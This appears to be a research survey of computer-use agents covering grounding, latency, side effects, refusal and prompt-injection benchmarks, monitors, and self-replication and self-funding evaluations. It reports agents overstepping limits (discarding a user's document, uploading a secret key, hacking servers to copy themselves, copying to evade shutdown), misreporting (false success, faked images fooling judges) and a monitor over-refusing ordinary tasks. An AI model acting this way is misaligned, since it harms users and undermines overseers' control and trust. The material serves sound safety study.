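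Accurate clicking doesn't guarantee a finished task. Qwen 3.8 27B made progress with 83% of its clicks, twice Kimi K3's share, yet completed fewer tasks. Strong models waste steps too. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the goal, which a score based only on the result would not show.

Training seems to matter more than size. Qwen 3.8 27B completed three times as many tasks as its predecessor of the same size, and the 125-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 beat Kimi K3, which is more than twenty times larger.

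Unfamiliar systems were harder for every open model. MiniMax M3 completed 40.2% of the tasks with uncommon applications but only 10.1% of those on unusual versions of Linux or its desktop. Qwen 3.6 27B completed none of the tasks on these unusual systems. Claude Opus 5's score fell much less, from 81.2% to 74.7%. Most training recordings probably come from the standard Ubuntu desktop, so a model can learn where buttons usually are on that desktop without learning how to find them elsewhere.

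### What better grounding has fixed

Inaccurate clicks were the most common failure in Xie and colleagues' 2024 experiments but a minor one in Dong and colleagues' 2026 audit. Models with enough GUI training now rarely miss an ordinary button.

The labels that XLANG Lab assigned to whole runs on OSWorld 2.0 help show what remains. A run could receive several labels:

| Problem | MiniMax M3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
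|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the screen or failing to use what it shows | 61.1% | 52.8% | 20.4% | 46.3% |
| Repeated attempts that lead nowhere | 95.4% | 81.5% | 56.5% | 90.7% |
| Drifting from the plan or the instructions | 81.5% | 41.7% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| Running out of steps or time | 31.5% | 12.0% | 0.9% | 24.1% |
| A final result that is nearly right but not exact | 95.4% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
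| Stopping early or wrongly declaring success | 75.0% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 79.6% |

GPT-5.5 produced the labels, including those for its own runs, and people checked them.

Difficulty with the screen remains common, partly because the category includes more than missed clicks. An agent can also misread which item is selected or misjudge whether two shapes line up. GPT-5.5's figure is low partly because it tends to use code, which lets it avoid much of the interface.

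MiniMax M3 drifted from the instructions and ran out of steps more often than the other models, so better training could plausibly reduce both problems in open models. The last two problems affected all four models about equally. MiniMax M3 was slightly less likely than the others to stop too early, probably because it often ran out of steps first. An operator who replaced an open model with any of these closed ones would still have to check the finished work.

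None of these four models is small. The smallest agents do poorly on OpenComputer, which suggests that they have the same problems more severely and can use a narrower range of software.

### Slow agents and moving screens

Slowness became a practical obstacle early on. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found that agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few. Most of the delay came from calling large models to plan and to review the agent's progress.

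The harness also adds delay. Aggarwal and colleagues measured about 2.5 seconds between a click in OSWorld's software and the next screenshot, including a fixed wait of two seconds. Over 318 steps, that is 13 minutes. They built a faster version that responds in less than a thirtieth of a second, but GPT-6 Astra took longer with it, 99 seconds per task instead of 90. Screenshots sometimes arrived before the application had reacted. After the model opened a "Save As" dialog, for example, the screenshot did not show the dialog, and the model had to take another.

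Open models were especially slow. Kimi K3 took 4.4 times as long as GPT-6 Astra to reach the same score on the short tasks. On the long tasks, Kimi K3 averaged 80 minutes per task at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra took 15 minutes at the "high" setting. That works out to about 73 seconds per step for Kimi K3 and 18 for GPT-6 Astra. The difference partly reflects how fast the hosting companies ran each model, but Kimi K3 also wrote nearly nine times as much text.

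Delay can also make a correct action fail. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to book a hotel room while an advertisement moves around the page. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the advertisement's close button and clicks where the button was, but by then it has moved. A more accurate grounding model would also miss, because it would be working from the same outdated screenshot. On the six tasks with moving screens, MiniMax M3 had a partial score of 6.4% and Qwen 3.7-Plus scored zero.

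AgentHijack, a test described in *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), adds nine kinds of more ordinary disturbance to OSWorld tasks, including pop-ups, changes in screen resolution and competing applications. Desktop-Delta Bench tests whether models can interpret the change from one screen to the next, without requiring them to finish a task.

GPT-5.5 scored 57.8% on the tasks with moving screens, partly by using code to work around interfaces that hindered it. In a browser game that requires quick reactions, it wrote a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. In the hotel task, it searched the website's code for hidden functions and used the browser's login to open the checkout page directly. It stopped before entering the personal details, which the user had asked to do.

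### Damage that the score leaves out

OSWorld 2.0 has eight separate checks for side effects, such as leaked passwords, damaged documents and weakened security settings. An agent can fail them and still earn full marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so when it had to upload a machine-learning project to a code-sharing site. It saw a secret access key in one of the files and uploaded the file anyway. In another run, an agent noticed that the disk had 398 megabytes left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk.

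XLANG Lab also reviewed all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for risky shortcuts. In about 14% of them, the agent extracted hidden information from an application, and in about 33% it bypassed the visible interface. Claude Opus 4.7 most often did the latter by changing the system's settings. Some of these shortcuts are probably harmless, since using code is often the better way to do a job. The counts cover only these two closed models, so they don't measure how often open agents take such shortcuts.

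Other shortcuts could destroy a user's work. While making a presentation, GPT-5.5 had trouble with LibreOffice and forcibly closed it five times, using a command that closes every open LibreOffice document on the machine. When the program offered to recover the lost document, the agent clicked "Discard" and confirmed without asking the user.

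## Checking whether refusals and caution survive

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. The open computer-use agents that researchers have tested refuse much less often, and they tend to trust whatever appears on the screen. It is less clear whether agent training removed the caution or the vision-language models they were built on had little to begin with.

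### Why a refusal may not carry over

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) suggests two reasons why a model that refuses harmful requests in chat may not refuse them as an agent. Refusal training mostly uses short conversations, while an agent's input also includes the screen's contents and a history of its actions. Many of the harmful things an agent can do, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account, may also be rare in the training data.

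Agent training could weaken refusals further. UI-TARS, OpenCUA and EvoCUA were trained mostly on examples of continuing a task or recovering from errors, and presumably on very few in which the right response was to refuse.

The harness can also discourage refusals. OSWorld's standard prompt instructs the model to try its best before declaring a task impossible. After a short reflection, the model may return only code or a special word such as FAIL, which leaves little room to object. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reused this prompt for some of its tests.

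A harmful goal can also be hard to detect from any single step. Clicking "Submit" looks the same on an honest loan application and a fraudulent one. In a composite agent, a grounding model such as GTA1 receives only a description of the button, so it has no basis for refusing.

### The same model in chat and in action

Kumar and colleagues built BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests for browser agents, each paired with a version for a chatbot. Most of the tests ran on imitation websites. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent.

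Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B kept much more of its caution as a browser agent, attempting only 10% of the requests. But when people reworded the requests it had refused, the total rose to 73%.

Adding a long web page to the chat requests had little effect on whether most models refused, and giving them tools had little effect either. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the models lacked safety training for agent work, which combines long pages with tools. Some agents wrote that they couldn't help and then carried on with the task, so counting those statements as refusals would have overstated their caution.

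Tian and colleagues tested models both as chatbots and as agents with a command line, using 52 common malicious prompts from their benchmark, CUAHarm. Meta's text-only, open-weight Llama 3.3 70B refused 86.5% of the prompts in chat and 55.8% as an agent, while the share it carried out rose from 9.6% to 44.2%. Part of that difference may come from extra filters on the companies' public chat sites, which Tian and colleagues list as their chatbot interfaces. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, refused more often as an agent.

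Llama 3.3 was even less cautious when the harm came from operating the computer, such as by disabling a firewall or leaking confidential data. It refused 9.6% of CUAHarm's 52 tasks of this kind and completed 65.4%.

### Telling refusal from weakness

An agent that completes few harmful tasks may simply be bad at using a computer. GPT-4o completed none of CUAHarm's 52 computer tasks when it worked through the screen, but it refused only six. With a command line it completed 30, so its score of zero was due to poor screen control.

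One way to separate the two is to give the agent a harmless version of each task, with the same structure and difficulty. Tian and colleagues did this with Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Harmful tasks | Harmless versions |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 31 | 43 |
| Refused | 16 | 0 |
| Failed in another way | 5 | 9 |

Claude could evidently have done about 12 of the 16 tasks it refused. The other four would probably have failed anyway.

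ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 completed 22 of the harmful tasks, refused two and failed 28 in other ways. Lack of ability prevented far more harm than refusals did, and that protection shrinks as agents improve. Tian and colleagues didn't run UI-TARS on the harmless versions of the tasks, which would have shown how many of the 28 failures were beyond its ability.

### How the backbones behave

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested three of the main open backbones directly. Of its 492 tasks, 254 place a threat in the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing website, and 238 begin with a risky instruction from the user. A language model judges from the agent's reasoning and actions whether it intended the risky behaviour, and separate scripts check whether the behaviour happened. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent showed risky intent,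 followed by the percentage in which it carried out the behaviour.

| Risk | Qwen2-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Llama 3.2 90B Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 100 / 77.8 | 100 / 76.5 | 100 / 73.2 |
| Misleading text on the screen | 66.7 / 75.0 | 53.1 / 68.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Dangerous system operations | 93.3 / 83.3 | 90.0 / 86.7 | 90.0 / 83.3 |
| Risky coding tasks | 100 / 73.2 | 100 / 65.9 | 100 / 97.6 |
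| Harmful office documents | 90.5 / 81.0 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 95.5 / 66.7 |
| Harmful images and other media | 100 / 18.4 | 100 / 10.2 | 30.0 / 28.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B went along with every request for harmful media but completed only a tenth of them, which again reflects limited ability. Its result on office documents looks more like caution, since it showed risky intent in about one task in 22. With misleading text, both Qwen models did harm more often than the judge detected risky intent. Agents can also do damage by accident, for example by clicking an advertisement while trying to close a pop-up.

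These rates show that the backbones were already quite incautious before anyone retrofitted them. The rates don't show how often such harm would happen in ordinary use, because the team favoured tasks that often triggered a risk in trial runs and made some of the risks easier to trigger.

Nobody has yet isolated the effect of the retrofit in these tests. RiOSWorld tested backbones but not their retrofitted versions, and the 2026 study below did the reverse. Running Qwen2.5-VL-72B and OpenCUA-72B on the same harmful tasks, and on a harmless version of each task, would help show whether refusals and caution survive the retrofit.

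### Misuse and hostile text

In *OS-Harm*, Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025) built 150 tasks on top of OSWorld, covering deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in what the agent reads) and the model's own misbehaviour. The closed models they tested complied with many of the misuse requests, were fairly vulnerable to injections and occasionally took unsafe actions.

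In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) later ran two open agents on OS-Harm and on VPI-Bench, where hostile instructions are planted on the screen. They also ran their own benchmark, OS-Blind, in which the user's request is harmless. The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended in harm. Every agent was protected by a prompt telling it to check for harm, a separate monitoring system called MirrorGuard, or Claude's own safety training.

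| Agent and protection | OS-Harm | VPI-Bench | OS-Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B, safety prompt | 37.3 | 52.1 | 94.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, safety prompt | 40.7 | 19.2 | 92.0 |
| EvoCUA-8B, MirrorGuard | 2.0 | 4.1 | 16.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, MirrorGuard | 1.8 | 14.2 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 9.0 | 65.3 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 9.3 | 44.3 | 48.0 |

On OS-Harm, the open agents with a safety prompt did harm about four times as often as Claude. On VPI-Bench, UI-TARS appears safer than either Claude model. This is weak evidence that it is cautious, because UI-TARS-1.5-7B also completes far fewer ordinary tasks and may have been unable to follow many of the planted instructions.

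### Harmless requests that end in harm

OS-Blind has 300 tasks. In some, the danger is something the agent encounters, such as a scam email or a fake pop-up. In others, the agent causes harm by doing what the user asked, such as forwarding a document that contains confidential passwords. Visiting a phishing site counts as harm only if the agent hands over information.

Ding and colleagues ran each agent three times per task. They counted a task as attempted if the agent went ahead without an explicit refusal in at least one run, and as harmful if at least one run caused harm. The two measures separate willingness from ability, but using three runs gives higher rates than a single run would.

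All six open agents attempted every task. The next table shows how often they caused harm without added protection.

| Agent | Danger in the surroundings | Harm from the agent's own work |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 96.2% | 91.5% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 100% | 95.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5 with Jedi-7B | 97.5% | 98.6% |
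| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 82.4% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 54.7% | 40.4% |

Where an open agent did less harm, the reason was more likely limited ability than caution. OpenCUA-72B caused less harm than the 32-billion-parameter version on system sabotage, which Ding and colleagues attribute to hallucinations over several steps.

When Claude refused, it almost always did so at the first step. After that it rarely reconsidered, even when the danger was obvious. Claude Opus 4.5 read an abusive message word for word and then forwarded it as requested. Both Claude models also ran setup scripts they hadn't read, because the project's instructions looked professional.

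Splitting the work with a planner made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less careful. It caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks when working alone and in 92.7% when it operated the screen for a GPT-5 planner in the CoAct-1 harness. To find out why, Ding and colleagues reran 43 tasks that Claude had consistently refused alone but never refused inside CoAct-1. Claude caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the user's original request, and in 79.1% when given the planner's list of subtasks instead. Claude couldn't reliably reconstruct the user's purpose either, and it caused harm in 86.1% when given its own guess at the original request.

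The planner detected the danger more often when it handed over larger subtasks. In a separate test on 80 tasks, it refused five when each subtask could last at most two steps and 15 when it had to hand over the whole task at once. The open composites described earlier often hand over a single click at a time.

Other 2026 work looks at accidental harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) traces many security risks to ambiguity in the user's instructions. *OSGuard* (2026) looks for harm done during ordinary tasks, as OSWorld 2.0's side-effect checks do, and scores the safety of both individual actions and whole runs.

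### Stopping points and confirmations

One way Microsoft built caution into Fara-7B, its open-weight browser agent, was to train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Some of these examples were based on screenshots from the training runs. Awadallah and colleagues also wrote a test of 111 harmful tasks in seven categories, including illegal activities, deception and harassment. They based some of the training examples on tasks from this test, so a good score would be weaker evidence of how the agent handles unfamiliar requests.

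Microsoft also taught Fara-7B to stop at critical points, such as the final step of a purchase. As Microsoft generated the training runs, a supervising agent looked for these points, and its decision to stop overrode everything else. The software then disabled every action except stopping, so the agent operating the browser had to write its own explanation of why it couldn't continue. Fara-7B learned from those explanations.

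Fara-7B could therefore fill in a booking but not complete it, whereas Fara1.5 can complete it once the user approves. Awadallah and colleagues sorted Fara1.5's training tasks by whether the user had authorised the irreversible step, whether they had specified the task fully and whether they had supplied the necessary personal details. If the user gives every detail but no permission, the agent should fill in the form and then ask before submitting it. If the user has also told it to submit, it should do so. A checker removed runs that passed a critical point without approval.

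Form-filling and conversations with users make up 12.5% of Fara1.5's training samples, while refusals and instruction-following together make up 0.1%. The capability tests don't measure whether the agent asks a real person at the right moment, because the test software answers every question with the same fixed reply. That reply also reminds the agent of the rule by telling it to continue without inventing information or crossing a critical point.

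Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent can prompt the user for confirmation before making payments or handling sensitive data. On real phones, the user can take over for logins, permissions and other high-risk steps, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*.

### Safeguards in the weights and in the harness

Further training can weaken safeguards in the model's weights, and any safeguards in the harness are lost if the operator stops using it.

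| Safeguard | Where it sits | If the operator changes the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Fara's learned refusals | Weights | They remain, though a new prompt may affect them |
| Fara's stopping points | Weights, plus a reminder in Fara-7B's prompt | The habit remains; the reminder may not |
| Qwen-UI-Agent's confirmations | The model writes the question and the harness delivers it | The question may never reach a person |
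| Safety prompt | Harness | It disappears |
| MirrorGuard or another monitor | Harness | It disappears |

Microsoft recommends a system prompt for Fara-7B that tells the model to stop at critical points. Testing the model without that prompt would show how much of its caution is in the weights.

A safety prompt did little to reduce harm by the open agents. Ding and colleagues tested it on 50 tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 had always caused harm. The prompt left EvoCUA-8B's rate of harm at 100% and lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's only from 96% to 90%. It halved Claude's rate, probably because such a prompt depends on earlier safety training and Claude had more of it.

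MirrorGuard worked better, cutting EvoCUA-8B's rate to 24%. It monitors each step and rewrites the agent's reasoning when it detects a risk. But the protected agent also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks, so people who need it for everyday work would be tempted to turn the protection off.

A monitor can also watch without intervening. Tian and colleagues had language models review agents' actions and reasoning, and on average the monitors detected 77% of the malicious tasks. That score covers only malicious tasks, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

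## Testing for resource acquisition and self-sufficiency

Even an agent with no safeguards stops when people stop paying for its machine, unless it can earn money, rent computing and restart itself without human help. Since 2024, several groups have tested some of these abilities, nearly always through a command line. None of the evaluations below tested them in an open agent that operates a screen.

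The closest evidence is a 2026 test of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model that H Company's Holo3 is built on. Researchers told it to set up a working copy of itself on another machine, and it failed in all 25 runs in which it tried. Qwen3.6-27B, a slightly newer model, succeeded in a third of its runs.

### Which parts need a screen

Self-sufficiency is several jobs, and a GUI helps with only some of them.

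| Part | Does it need a GUI? | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | For some work: code and text need only commands, while design and video software often needs a screen | Finding clients and delivering work they accept |
| Receiving money | Mostly for setting up the account | Checks on who owns the account |
| Opening and keeping accounts | Often, because sign-up pages are made for people | Identity checks, expired logins, fraud controls |
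| Renting machines | Mostly for signing up; cloud companies then take orders by command | A working means of payment |
| Running its own weights | No | Enough processor memory |
| Recovering from shutdown | No | Access to a machine that is still running |

Screen control matters most for accounts, which is also where UI-TARS and Qwen-UI-Agent can ask a person to take over.

### Skills tested one at a time

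The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark called RepliBench that divides replication into separate tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups them into obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine it runs on. The tasks are all simplified versions of real ones, and include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

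AISI reports results for 11 of its 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The leading models were better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at installing a copy of themselves and keeping it running. They may still have trouble passing identity checks. The original RepliBench paper reported that models struggled with these, and AISI's later report gives no separate score for them.

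An agent that does well on the separate tasks involved in self-replication may still fail at the whole process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in RepliBench's original tests, Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 task families when one success in ten tries counted as a pass. The benchmark never combined the tasks into a single run. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four 13% of the time. AISI, which created RepliBench, considers current models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its account of the benchmark mentions no agent that operates a computer through its screen.

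### Copying with the machine supplied

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested the copying stage as one continuous task. The Fudan University team told Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the text-only relatives of two vision backbones, to replicate themselves as running instances on the same device. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama 3.1 in five, and neither model refused in any trial.

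The setup helped the models a great deal by putting their own files in the starting folder and providing a machine with eight A100 processors, enough to run two copies at once. The models still had to work out how their own software fitted together, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. In one failed trial, the agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down the one running its own model.

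The team's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covered 32 models. This time, a model's copy of itself had to run in a separate container, a walled-off environment that behaves much like a second computer. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in seven, and Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

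The 2025 study lists "resource acquisition" as its first milestone, but the term overstates what the agent did. The agent used credentials supplied by the researchers to request a container that already had a processor attached. The researchers also supplied the weights and the scripts for starting the model, but left the agent to find some necessary software. Both Fudan studies are good evidence that mid-sized open models can carry out a long technical installation by command line, but neither tested whether a model could pay for anything.

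*SOCK* (2025), a command-line benchmark for replication and persistence, also objects that earlier work under-represents real constraints such as computing power and the money to pay for it. It tested eight models, and 65% of the model-task combinations succeeded.

### Breaking into the machine first

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, removed one form of help, the agent's initial access to the second machine. The agent had to break in through a flaw in a web application, then install its own weights and harness there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

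| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (Holo3's backbone) | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 36 | 29 | 81% |

The closed models can't copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Their scores therefore measure skill at the task and not self-replication in the strict sense.

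Holo3's backbone gained full control of the target in nine of its 25 runs but never located the model files. With so few runs, its true success rate on the full task could still be as high as about 13%. The study didn't test Holo3 itself, but H Company trained it to operate a desktop, which this task didn't require, so there is little reason to expect it to perform very differently. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has the same number of parameters as the backbone and is one version newer, so its result is a better guide to where such agents are heading.

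The table leaves out refusals, which were frequent for some models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. But the Qwen models' refusals depended partly on how the prompt described the task, and fine-tuning can remove refusals altogether.

Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the team gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt, and it spread through three further machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In controlled tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The targets had different flaws, so the copying may not have caused the decline.

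The agents still had substantial help. The prompt named the target, each application had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agents could find the server's login details through the application. Every target already had suitable processors and enough disk space. Air and colleagues expect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, poorly protected servers with such hardware, a stage they didn't test.

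A later experiment also divided the job into stages. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then replicated itself 88% of the time, completing the whole sequence roughly 37% of the time. The 88% replication rate depended on ready-made tools.

Researchers disagree about how easily such copies could hide. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that current models are so large that covert spread would be easy to detect. Air and colleagues, however, note that large transfers are routine on machines that run AI models, and that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to detect an intrusion. Neither side has tested detection. Hintze's experiments do show that, for now, a large model can't realistically reproduce by training a successor because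 the computing costs too much, so a self-sufficient agent would need somewhere to run the weights it already has.

### Shutdown, and whether a model would try

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of "rogue replication" in 2024. As Air and colleagues summarise it, METR treats agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat. In their 2025 study, Pan and colleagues quote a passage arguing that a badly behaved agent can do only limited harm while people can easily catch it and switch it off, and that replication would remove that limit. The argument concerns what would follow if agents could replicate, so it includes no success rate, and it applies however an agent operates a computer.

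Evidence on recovery from shutdown is thin. In the 2025 Fudan study, the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B to prevent its process from being killed, and in the one run they report, a new instance started as soon as they killed the old one. In another scenario, the agent read that an upgrade would shut it down permanently and copied itself to a new server. The researchers had not told it to replicate, but they had told it to "maintain the system's persistent operation", and the upgrade notice mentioned the risk of self-replication. Both cases show that the model could avoid or recover from shutdown when told to keep something running, but they provide little evidence about whether it would do so unasked.

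AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models attempted it, but only under operational pressure and with access to a cluster of machines. Whether a model attempts replication spontaneously matters less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anybody who downloads the weights can instruct the model to replicate.

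Companies that once tracked autonomous replication now give it less weight. Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously, but the 2026 version drops that threshold. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category that no longer delays a release. Meta is the only backbone developer that reported testing autonomous operation, and its test was a simulated cyberattack.

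### Paid work

An agent needs income to cover its own costs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do work that people had already been paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects, most of them through the job site Upwork, in fields including architecture, game development, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects were worth $143,991 in total, an average of about $600 each.

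Each agent received the client's brief and the input files. Three human evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of accepted projects is the automation rate.

| System | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, operating a screen | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5, command line | October 2025 | 1.7% |
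| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

The newer scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The table includes no open-weight models, so it doesn't show how much an open agent could earn.

The top score rose more than sixfold in about nine months, partly because of the harness. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opened the files and sent faulty work back. The agents also had an A100 processor, computer-use tools and up to 24 hours per project. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the other two could spend up to $50.

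Those budgets matter for self-sufficiency because an agent has to pay for its failures too. If every attempt used its full budget, one accepted project would cost about $950 with Fable 5, $600 with Opus 4.8 and $800 with GPT-5.5, so none would have made a profit at the average project price of $600. Real spending may have been well below the limits, but the projects that agents completed in 2025 were also mostly cheap. Manus's six accepted projects were worth $1,720, an average of $287 each.

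The index also leaves out the hardest commercial steps. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, and the agents didn't have to find work, agree on a price or collect payment. The freelancers who supplied projects had completed 89 earlier jobs on average, a record that a new account lacks whether a person or an agent runs it.

### The monthly bill

Each model parameter takes two bytes of memory at the usual 16-bit precision, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. A model of 35 billion parameters therefore needs about 70 gigabytes at 16 bits, which just fits on one 80-gigabyte A100. Air and colleagues ran their 35-billion-parameter models on one of these. They put the rent at $1 to $2 an hour, which comes to about $730 to $1,460 a month.

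A trillion-parameter model needs about 500 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, or 1,000 at 8 bits. H100 processors hold 80 gigabytes each and usually come in servers of eight, so the model would need one server at 4 bits or two at 8 bits. Air and colleagues put the price of a pair of H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, or $2.50 to $4 each.

| Model | Processors | Monthly rent | Accepted projects needed, at $287 each |
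|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters, 16-bit | 1 A100 | $730–1,460 | 3–6 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4-bit | 8 H100s | $14,600–23,400 | 51–82 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8-bit | 16 H100s | $29,200–46,700 | 102–163 |

The trillion-parameter rows are close to the minimum. Yu and colleagues used six servers with eight H200s each for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. With the same memory per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need about 30 H100s.

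A desktop for the agent to work on adds only about $37 a month at five cents an hour, the low price assumed earlier for practice machines. This brings the small model's monthly bill to between $770 and $1,500. The project counts in the table account for the desktop but not for platform fees, taxes or unpaid invoices.

To see how good the agent would have to be, let $R$ be the monthly bill, $n$ the number of projects it attempts and $v$ the average price of an accepted one. The success rate at which it breaks even is

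$$r = \frac{R}{n\,v}$$

If each attempt takes 24 hours, the agent makes about 30 a month. At $287 per accepted project, the small model would need a success rate of 9% to 17% to break even, roughly what Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 achieved in July 2026. But one processor can serve several agents at once. With four working in parallel at the same speed, the break-even rate falls to between 2% and 4%, which closed systems had reached before July 2026.

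Many hobbyists could afford the rent for a small model. Air and colleagues note that their smaller models could also run on consumer graphics cards, with no rent to pay. The success rate is uncertain. Open models completed fewer than 5% of OSWorld 2.0's long workflows in the first published results, and a Remote Labor Index project takes a person several times as long as one of those workflows.

The trillion-parameter model is probably more capable, but it would need dozens of accepted projects every month. A server large enough to run it can also run many agents in parallel, so the agents could in principle do that much work, but winning that many commissions would take a real business.

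An agent that broke into other people's machines would not have to rent servers. It would still have to avoid detection and find machines with suitable processors, a stage that Air and colleagues left out.

### How much a screen adds

The argument that screen skills matter is based on the work people pay for. Much of the Remote Labor Index consists of projects in design, video, architecture and similar fields, where the results have to look right in the client's software. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures came from agents that couldn't check their own visual work. The July 2026 results also support this argument. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human judges with AI, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold, according to 新智元. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model.

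Shell commands alone are also not enough for ordinary office work. In the StateAct experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse on OSWorld 2.0 with only a shell than in a standard computer-use harness.

The GPT-5 results are weak evidence against the value of the screen. GPT-5 earned $1,180 using the command line and $858 using the screen, but it had only four projects accepted with the first and two with the second, a difference that could easily be chance. It also dates from a time when models were much worse at operating a desktop. The 2026 agents had computer-use tools and did far better, but they also had stronger models and a critic, so their scores don't show how much the screen itself helped.

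The opposing argument is that screen control adds little because other obstacles remain. Every replication result reported here for an open model, including the chain across three continents, came from a command line. In Air and colleagues' tests, runs that failed after copying had begun typically overflowed the model's context or timed out during the transfer, and screen control would not have prevented either failure. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites research concluding that copying alone doesn't make a system dangerous and that its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more. Websites that block bots or show CAPTCHAs also hinder agents, even those that click accurately.

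Identity checks are an obstacle for an agent acting alone, since models struggled even with simplified ones in the original RepliBench tests. But a person who wants an agent to run unattended can open the accounts and pay the first month's rent. The agent might then continue without human help, but it would have to keep its accounts working for months despite expired logins, changed pages and unexpected requests for confirmation. Most of these problems appear on a screen, so GUI skill probably matters more for keeping accounts than for copying weights.

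Under either view, reliability limits how long an agent can last. An agent with a 90% chance of getting through each month without a fatal mistake, such as missing a payment or getting locked out of an account, would have only about a 28% chance of lasting a year ($0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$).

A direct test would put an open vision-language model and the computer-use agent built on it in the same closed environment, with an imitation bank, cloud provider and job site, and run each with and without access to a screen. XLANG Lab already hosts an imitation bank and email service for OSWorld 2.0. The test would measure how many simulated months each system kept paying its own bill.
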